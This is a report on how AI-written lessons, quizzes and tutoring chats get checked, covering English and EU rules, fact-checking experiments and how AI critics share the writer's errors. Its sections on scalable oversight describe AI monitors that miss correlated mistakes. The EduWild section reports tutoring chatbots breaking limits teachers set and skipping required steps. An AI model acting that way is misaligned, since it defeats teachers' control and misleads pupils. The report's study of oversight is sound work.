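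The Texas investigation also describes an official approval that did not examine the lessons. In 2025, the state's board of education rejected Alpha's application to run a publicly funded charter school. Most of Alpha's Texas campuses have since entered the state's voucher programme, which uses public money to pay private school fees. The office that runs the programme checked four things: that a school operates in Texas, is accredited, has been open for at least two years and gives pupils a standardised test each year. A spokesperson for the programme said the board's earlier concerns were not relevant.

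The checklist is well made in that all four items are easy to observe, but none of them covers what the school teaches. Arshad reports that more than 2,600 public school pupils in Texas and South Carolina now use Alpha's platform. Public schools have trained teachers who could notice a faulty lesson, if they get to see it.

### England's product standards

The Department for Education's *Generative AI*, last updated in January 2026, sets safety standards for AI products used in England's schools. It is written mainly for the companies that supply these products, but schools can also use it to judge what they buy.

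Much of it concerns ordinary safety. Products for learners must block harmful content, alert staff when a pupil tries to reach it, and avoid encouraging children to treat a chatbot as a friend. By default, they must also give hints before full solutions. A tool that only helps teachers write lesson plans is exempt from the sections on filtering, monitoring and cognitive development, which apply to products that learners use. It must still meet the standards on security, privacy, intellectual property, testing and governance.

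Those sections don't require a supplier to measure how often its lessons are wrong or to have a subject specialist check them, though some of the wording comes close. Suppliers must have evidence for any claims they make, so a company that advertised accurate lessons ought to be able to show that they are accurate. Products should "consistently perform as intended", which could cover accuracy if it was part of the stated purpose. Developers of products that learners use should consult educators, child safety experts and psychologists, and publish records of expert oversight, but the aim is to protect children's development. The sections mention teacher approval as one way to stop pupils switching freely from a mode that coaches or tests them to one that gives full solutions, not as a check that the solutions are right.

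The department's training module for school staff, *Safe use of generative AI in education module 3* (2025), has a similar emphasis, grouping the main risks under safeguarding, ethics, data and intellectual property. Under a separate policy paper, the person who produces a document and their organisation are responsible for its quality, whether or not AI helped to write it. This makes it clear who is to blame for a wrong answer key, but the person responsible for a lesson may not know the subject well enough to spot its errors.

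UNESCO, the United Nations education agency, published guidance on generative AI for schools and universities in 2023. It recommends a minimum age of 13 for using AI tools in class and calls for teacher training. The guidance is advice to governments, so it can't require a publisher or school to have anyone check a lesson.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act is binding law, and it covers the people who oversee AI in more detail. Its strictest duties apply to uses it classes as high-risk. In education, the Act as adopted in 2024 lists four: deciding who gets into a school or course, evaluating what students have learned (including when the result guides their later learning), assessing what level of education someone should receive, and monitoring tests for cheating. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) confirms that an AI system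 isn't high-risk simply because a school uses it.

Writing a lesson plan, a story or a quiz question isn't on the high-risk list, but marking the quiz may be. In the example of the seasons question with the wrong answer key, a system that used the key to mark a girl wrong and send her back to an easier unit would probably count as high-risk, while the system that wrote the key would not.

Three articles matter most for human review:

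| Article | What it covers | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | High-risk systems | The supplier must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it | 2 December 2027 |
| 26 | High-risk systems | The organisation using the system must give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority | 2 December 2027 |
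| 50 | AI-written text published to inform the public on matters of public interest | The publisher must disclose that AI wrote it, unless it has gone through human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility | 2 August 2026 |

The first two dates are new. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them when it came into force in late July. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) explains that the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 still applies to the duty to label published text.

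Article 14 is unusual in mentioning automation bias, but people can be aware of a bias and still fail to resist it. In the teaching-video experiment, the researchers warned their experts that the AI could be wrong, and the experts still objected to fewer than half of the planted scores.

Article 26 comes closest to a rule about the reviewer's knowledge, because it requires "competence", which the Act doesn't define. A regulator might decide that overseeing an AI that marks chemistry requires knowing some chemistry, but the preamble singles out AI literacy, which means understanding what AI systems can do and what risks they carry. A trial that Sánchez reviews suggests that AI literacy may not be enough. All 44 doctors in it had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, yet those who received faulty AI advice reasoned less accurately than those who received sound advice. The trial had no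 untrained group for comparison, so the course may still have helped somewhat.

The exemption in Article 50 bears most directly on checkbox review, because a publisher that reviews its text no longer has to tell readers that AI wrote it. The article doesn't specify what the reviewer must check or know, or how long the review should take. A publisher could try to rely on a completed checklist, and we can't yet say whether a court would accept that. The disclosure rule applies to text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, which might include an article for teenagers about an election but will include few worksheets, such as a page of fractions.

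None of these rules expressly requires the person who checks an AI-written lesson to know the subject. England's Teachers' Standards, which are older and unrelated to AI, come closer because they require teachers to have a secure knowledge of the subjects they teach. But the standards don't apply to a publisher's reviewers, and schools short of specialists still ask teachers to cover subjects other than their own.

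## What helps when the right expert is not available?

A village school may have nobody who studied physics, and a small publisher may not know anyone who reads Kannada. Adding more reviewers who lack the same knowledge won't solve this. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) argues that crowds of non-specialists can handle simple jobs such as labelling pictures, but can't reliably judge whether health advice is sound. A publisher or school can still find more errors in several ways, though most of the evidence on these comes from adults recruited online to judge general facts, and very little comes from people who review children's lessons.

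### Put the textbook beside the draft

Farooq and colleagues propose that AI tools for teachers should ask for the relevant standard, such as a textbook chapter or marking scheme, before generating anything, and then show it beside each output. They haven't tested this, but it addresses a real problem, that reviewers look up only what they doubt. A teacher who believes that a bulb uses up current has no reason to open the textbook, but she might notice the conflict if the textbook's sentence about current were already on the screen.

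Fact-checking experiments suggest that giving reviewers reference material would help somewhat. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people recruited online to judge 20 claims each, half of them false. People who saw only the claim were right 59% of the time, compared with 73% for those who also saw ten paragraphs from Wikipedia. Reading the paragraphs took about two and a half minutes per claim, so a page with eight facts would take about 20 minutes.

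The reviewer also has to understand the source. Suppose the worksheet says a bulb uses up some of the current, and the textbook says the current is the same at every point in a series circuit. Someone who doesn't know what a series circuit is may not realise that the two statements conflict.

Sources can also fail to settle whether a claim is true. One false claim in the experiment was that the Bee Gees had toured eleven times. A participant found a couple of tours in the articles and nothing about eleven, then judged the claim true. A teacher could likewise accept a false claim on a worksheet because the textbook neither confirms nor contradicts it.

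Some material has no standard to display, because no textbook contains the right plot for a story set in Accra or the right words to encourage a particular child. A teacher can sometimes write the missing standard herself. One of the teachers in Punjab accepted AI wording for encouraging messages only after telling the model about the student's circumstances, which requires knowing the student.

### Restrict what the AI can draw on

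A publisher can also give the AI model a collection of vetted material and instruct it to use only that, as Oak does with its own lessons. This should make the model less likely to invent things, but it can still misinterpret the material.

Si and colleagues tested how accurately the version of ChatGPT available in mid-2023 could judge claims with and without Wikipedia paragraphs as sources. It judged 59.5% of the claims correctly without sources and 78.0% with them. When it had the paragraphs, its accuracy was 67.6% if some of the necessary evidence was missing and 80.4% if all of it was there. The model therefore still misjudged about a fifth of the claims for which it had all the necessary evidence.

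In one case, the claim, written in flowery language, was that Charles Evans Hughes, an American judge, had died in Massachusetts and been buried in New York. ChatGPT replied that this was false because Hughes died in Massachusetts and his grave is in the Bronx. But the Bronx is in New York City, so those facts supported the claim. A current model would be much less likely to make this mistake, and people had written these claims to be confusing. Still, even when a sentence has a good source attached, a reviewer needs to read the passage and see whether it supports the sentence.

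### Give the reviewer an AI fact-checker

A second AI model might help a reviewer who doesn't know the subject. Si and colleagues also tested this by showing some participants ChatGPT's verdict on each claim with a short explanation. These participants were right 74% of the time, about the same as those who read the Wikipedia paragraphs, and needed only one minute per claim.

The average hides a serious problem, which appears when the results are split by whether ChatGPT's explanation reached the right verdict.

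| What participants saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| One explanation for the claim and one against | 73% | 56% |

People who read a wrong explanation from ChatGPT did worse than chance. Many said the explanations looked convincing, or that they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the topic. Seeing arguments on both sides protected them from wrong explanations, but also made the right ones less useful.

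An earlier experiment was more encouraging. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) let people question an AI model freely instead of just reading its verdict. They used a method called sandwiching, in which the model knows more about the task than the participants but less than experts. On multiple-choice exam questions that often needed specialist knowledge, people alone averaged 57.2%, the model alone scored 65.6% at best, and people using the model averaged 75.4%. The researchers estimated that experts would score 90%.

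The participants got more out of the model by questioning it carefully. They asked for facts and definitions before asking for help with the whole question. They also asked whether each option was true, and restarted the conversation before each new option so that one answer wouldn't influence the next. A reviewer could do the same with a doubtful quiz question.

But the participants saw the correct answer after every question, so they could learn which tactics worked. A reviewer without subject knowledge can't learn this way. The participants also sometimes accepted confident false claims they couldn't check. When the group's combined answer had the highest possible confidence, 99%, it was right only 81% of the time.

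Both experiments used models that are now very old. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer test at Google DeepMind. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict on sentences written by Google's Gemini. Different groups of online workers saw different parts of this output.

On the 280 sentences where the AI fact-checker was least sure, people working alone were right 69.3% of the time. Showing them only the search results and quotations raised this to 73.3%. The gain came mainly from sentences where the AI's verdict, which people didn't see, was right (79.3%, compared with 71.3% unaided). When the verdict was wrong, the quotations did no measurable harm. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to as much as 86% when the verdict was right but lowered it below the unaided level when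 the verdict was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

This is a good reason to show inexperienced reviewers the quotations and hide the verdict, but the benefit may not last. After the workers had practised, the quotations no longer helped, and the full output with a verdict and confidence score made them less accurate than when they worked alone.

### Why a second AI model may miss the same errors

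An AI critic is most useful if it makes different mistakes from the model that wrote the lesson. Suppose a model writes 1,000 quiz questions with 20 wrong answer keys, and the critic can answer 95% of the questions correctly. If the two models' mistakes are unrelated, the critic will flag about 19 of the 20 wrong keys.

Now suppose it shares the writer's misconception on 15 of them. It will object to only the other five. Since it gets 50 questions wrong, it will also object to about 35 correct keys. The reviewer then has 40 objections to sort through without knowing the subject, while 15 wrong keys have a second approval.

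These numbers are invented, but AI models do share many mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, had several models judge texts, including students' chemistry answers and language learners' essays, against written criteria and compared the results with human judgements. When one model, Jev, was most confidently wrong, the language models repeated its answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were unrelated. Passing Jev's uncertain cases to a second AI judge improved on the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points. Some of these shared errors may be differences in strictness, since the AI judges tended to give lower scores than people did on most of the rating scales.

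Using a critic model from another company should help a little. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' errors are more alike when the models share a developer or base design. Errors are also more alike among accurate models, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that mistakes become more similar as models improve. A publisher that picks the best available writer and critic may therefore get two models with much the same gaps. A critic with something the writer lacked, such as the class textbook or a calculator, has a better chance of finding errors the writer missed.

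AI critics can still be worth using. The AI judge built by Dong and colleagues caught the mistake about when cells copy their DNA, which all 12 experts had missed. The experts' own scores also came slightly closer to the reference after they saw the judge's, although there was no comparison group. But the judge scored factual accuracy too high, by an average of 0.83 points on a five-point scale, and by 0.66 when the researchers swapped in a different model. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* also reports that a leading model agreed poorly with experts unless researchers had built the experts' reasoning into it, and that rewriting its instructions didn't close the gap.

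A reviewer can reasonably treat an AI critic's objection to a claim as a reason to look the claim up, but the critic's approval is not a reason to skip checking.

### Save specialists for the riskiest items

A publisher that can't afford to have a specialist review every item can still pay for some of a specialist's time. It then has to decide which items to send for review.

One option is to have people check only the items on which the AI is uncertain. Jain and colleagues ran their fact-checker 50 times on each of 1,918 sentences. They accepted the majority verdict when more than 62% of the runs agreed, and sent the other 280 sentences to people. The AI was right on only 60.5% of those, while the people's majority verdict was right on 71.3%. Overall accuracy rose from 87.7% for the AI alone to 89.3% with human review, and to 91.3% when the reviewers also had the quotations. The reviewers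 weren't specialists, and specialists might have done even better.

Those 280 sentences were 15% of the total but contained about 47% of the AI's errors. No person reviewed the other 125 or so errors, because the AI had been wrong fairly consistently. The researchers also chose the 62% cut-off using the same results, so the gain might be smaller on new material.

Another option is to choose which items specialists review by the kind of item. Suppose a publisher has 1,000 items and enough specialist time to review 150 of them. The table gives invented error rates, counting only errors that could mislead a child.

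| Kind of item | Number | Share with an error | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translated passages | 40 | 25% | 10 |
| Learning objectives | 30 | 20% | 6 |
| Portrayals of a culture | 20 | 20% | 4 |
| Answer keys | 60 | 5% | 3 |
| Everything else | 850 | 2% | 17 |

If specialists find 80% of the errors in whatever they check and introduce no new ones, how many errors remain depends on which items they check. A random sample of 150 items would contain about 6 of the 40 errors, and specialists would find 5, leaving 35 in the material. The top four rows also add up to 150 items but contain 23 errors. Specialists would find about 18 of these, leaving 22.

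This also assumes that each item takes equally long to check, that all errors do equal harm, and that the publisher can spend the money on the right people, since hiring a physicist doesn't help check a Kannada translation. A publisher might reasonably care more about a wrong answer key, because it causes children's correct answers to be marked wrong. The most important assumption is that the publisher has guessed correctly which items are risky. The choice of categories follows what reviewers found in India, where curators had to rewrite most of the translations and expand the learning objectives. If every kind of item had the same 4% error rate, choosing by category would find no more errors than choosing at random.

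Checking a random sample lets the publisher estimate the error rate of the whole batch. If specialists check 150 random items from a batch of 1,000 and find no errors, and would have noticed any that were there, the publisher can be fairly confident that the error rate is below about 2%. If they check only the 150 riskiest items, the publisher can't estimate the error rate in the other 850.

The publisher can do some of both. It could leave 30 of the answer keys unchecked and use the time to check 30 items picked at random from everything the specialists would otherwise skip. On average, this would reduce the number of errors found by less than one. The publisher couldn't learn much about a single batch from 30 items, since a sample that small could easily contain no errors even if 5% of the items were wrong. After ten similar batches, though, it would have 300 random checks and a much better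 idea of what it has been missing.

Specialists can also help slightly outside their own field. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes asking experts who can't answer a question to rule out an option they know is wrong. The method is meant for testing AI on problems too hard for any one expert, but it is also well suited to checking answer keys. A chemist who is sure that the option marked correct is false has found an error in the key, even if she doesn't know which of the other three options is right.

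### Pay cultural insiders, and give them sets to read

A publisher that needs someone to check a story set in Ghana should hire a Ghanaian reviewer rather than ask a Ghanaian colleague for a favour. The colleague has her own work to do and may find it awkward to object to a book that is nearly finished. Hiring a reviewer gives that person time, a clear task and permission to reject the story. The publisher should do this before it pays for illustrations, and pay the same fee whether or not the reviewer approves the story.

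Suppose the publisher has 60 stories, 20 each for Norway, Ghana and Mexico. Two people from each country could split its 20 stories and mark any wrong details. Each would read ten, about the number at which stories started to repeat in the study of 236 countries, so the publisher should also ask them whether the plots seem alike. Another person could then read four stories from each country, with the names and foods blanked out, to look for a plot that all three countries share.

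That makes 72 readings. At 15 minutes each, they would take 18 paid hours, including only three for the extra reader. The plan is untested, and it provides only one insider's opinion of each story. A second opinion would be worth having on subjects where families differ, such as weddings and religion.

Insiders may be hard to find for a small language or a remote region. If the material is a lesson, they also need to know the subject.

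### Collect errors after release

Teachers and children will find some of the errors that remain, but a publisher won't hear about most of them unless it makes reporting easy. If each question has a button that automatically records the question and its version, a busy teacher can report an error with less effort than by email.

Asking teachers what they changed may also help, since many, like those in Karnataka, adapt lessons without writing anything down. A short question after the lesson, such as "Did you correct anything?", might reveal some of these changes.

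Children's answers are another source of evidence, and the publisher can check them as it would in a trial with pupils. It should look again at any question on which the strongest pupils keep losing marks, even if most children are marked correct, because the answer key may contain a misconception that most children share.

A subject specialist has to check the reported errors, which takes some of their scarce time. The publisher can at least use the confirmed errors to decide where to spend the rest of it. If most of them are in translations, for example, the publisher can send more translations to a specialist next time.

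All of this comes too late for the first class to use the material.

### When the AI writes to a child live

Nobody can check a chatbot's reply in advance, because it doesn't exist until the child types something. A company can instead use prewritten hints, which a specialist can check beforehand. But in the UK maths trial, far fewer students corrected their mistake after a prewritten hint than after a supervised chat. If no tutor is available to approve each chat message, the remaining option is to read the conversations afterwards.

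*EduWild* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) examined 900 conversations between 35 chatbots and their intended users, mainly students. College educators had set up the chatbots by writing instructions in plain English. All the users were adults, so the results may not carry over to children.

The researchers looked for 29 kinds of failure, then wrote extra instructions to prevent the six most common. They tested the instructions with 200 other college students, who pretended to be the chatbots' intended users. Half used one of ten original chatbots, and the rest used a version with the extra instructions. The table shows the share of conversations with each failure.

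| Failure | Real conversations | Test, original chatbots | Test, extra instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped a step the teacher required | 53.8% | 43.9% | 32.2% |
| Didn't explain its role | 33.4% | 6.9% | 0.9% |
| Gave too much information at once | 27.1% | 39.7% | 7.6% |
| Asked several questions at once | 21.1% | 27.7% | 1.1% |
| Broke a limit the teacher had set | 16.6% | 12.1% | 5.0% |
| Gave incorrect content | 10.1% | 10.3% | 2.1% |
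| Gave answers away too early | 8.6% | 6.0% | 9.8% |

Skipped steps were about five times as common as incorrect content. A reviewer who read only individual replies could miss them, because each reply may be fine while the conversation leaves out something the teacher wanted. The educators had tested their chatbots, but half of their conversations lasted less than 1.3 minutes, compared with 3.2 minutes for the intended users. A short test may end before the chatbot reaches the step it would skip.

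Reading the conversations as a set can also show which chatbot needs attention. One of the 35 chatbots gave answers away too early in about 54% of its 113 conversations, accounting for roughly four fifths of all such cases. Its author could have fixed most of the problem by changing its instructions.

The extra instructions reduced the average number of the six targeted failures per conversation from 1.4 to 0.5. However, the chatbot gave answers early more often, which the instructions didn't target. With only 100 students in each group, this could be chance, but it's also plausible that a chatbot told to ask fewer questions gives the answer sooner. A school that changes its chatbot's instructions should therefore read a set of conversations from after the change and look for new problems.

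The figures for incorrect content are less certain than the others. Nine in ten of the chatbots had a reference file attached, such as a syllabus or textbook, yet the chatbots still gave incorrect content in 91 of the 900 conversations. The real number may be higher, because an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did most of the labelling and may have made some of the same mistakes as the chatbots. Its labels closely matched those of two of the researchers on a sample of 45 conversations (kappa 0.85), but that figure covers all 29 kinds of failure together, including skipped steps, which anyone with the teacher's instructions can spot. The two researchers are also unlikely to have been specialists in all the chatbots' subjects, which ranged from art history to health sciences.

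The students had used the chatbots through anonymous links, so nobody could contact those in the 91 conversations to correct what they had been told. A school could make corrections possible by keeping each child's name with the record, but it would then hold a named record of everything the child had typed to the chatbot, including anything unrelated to schoolwork.
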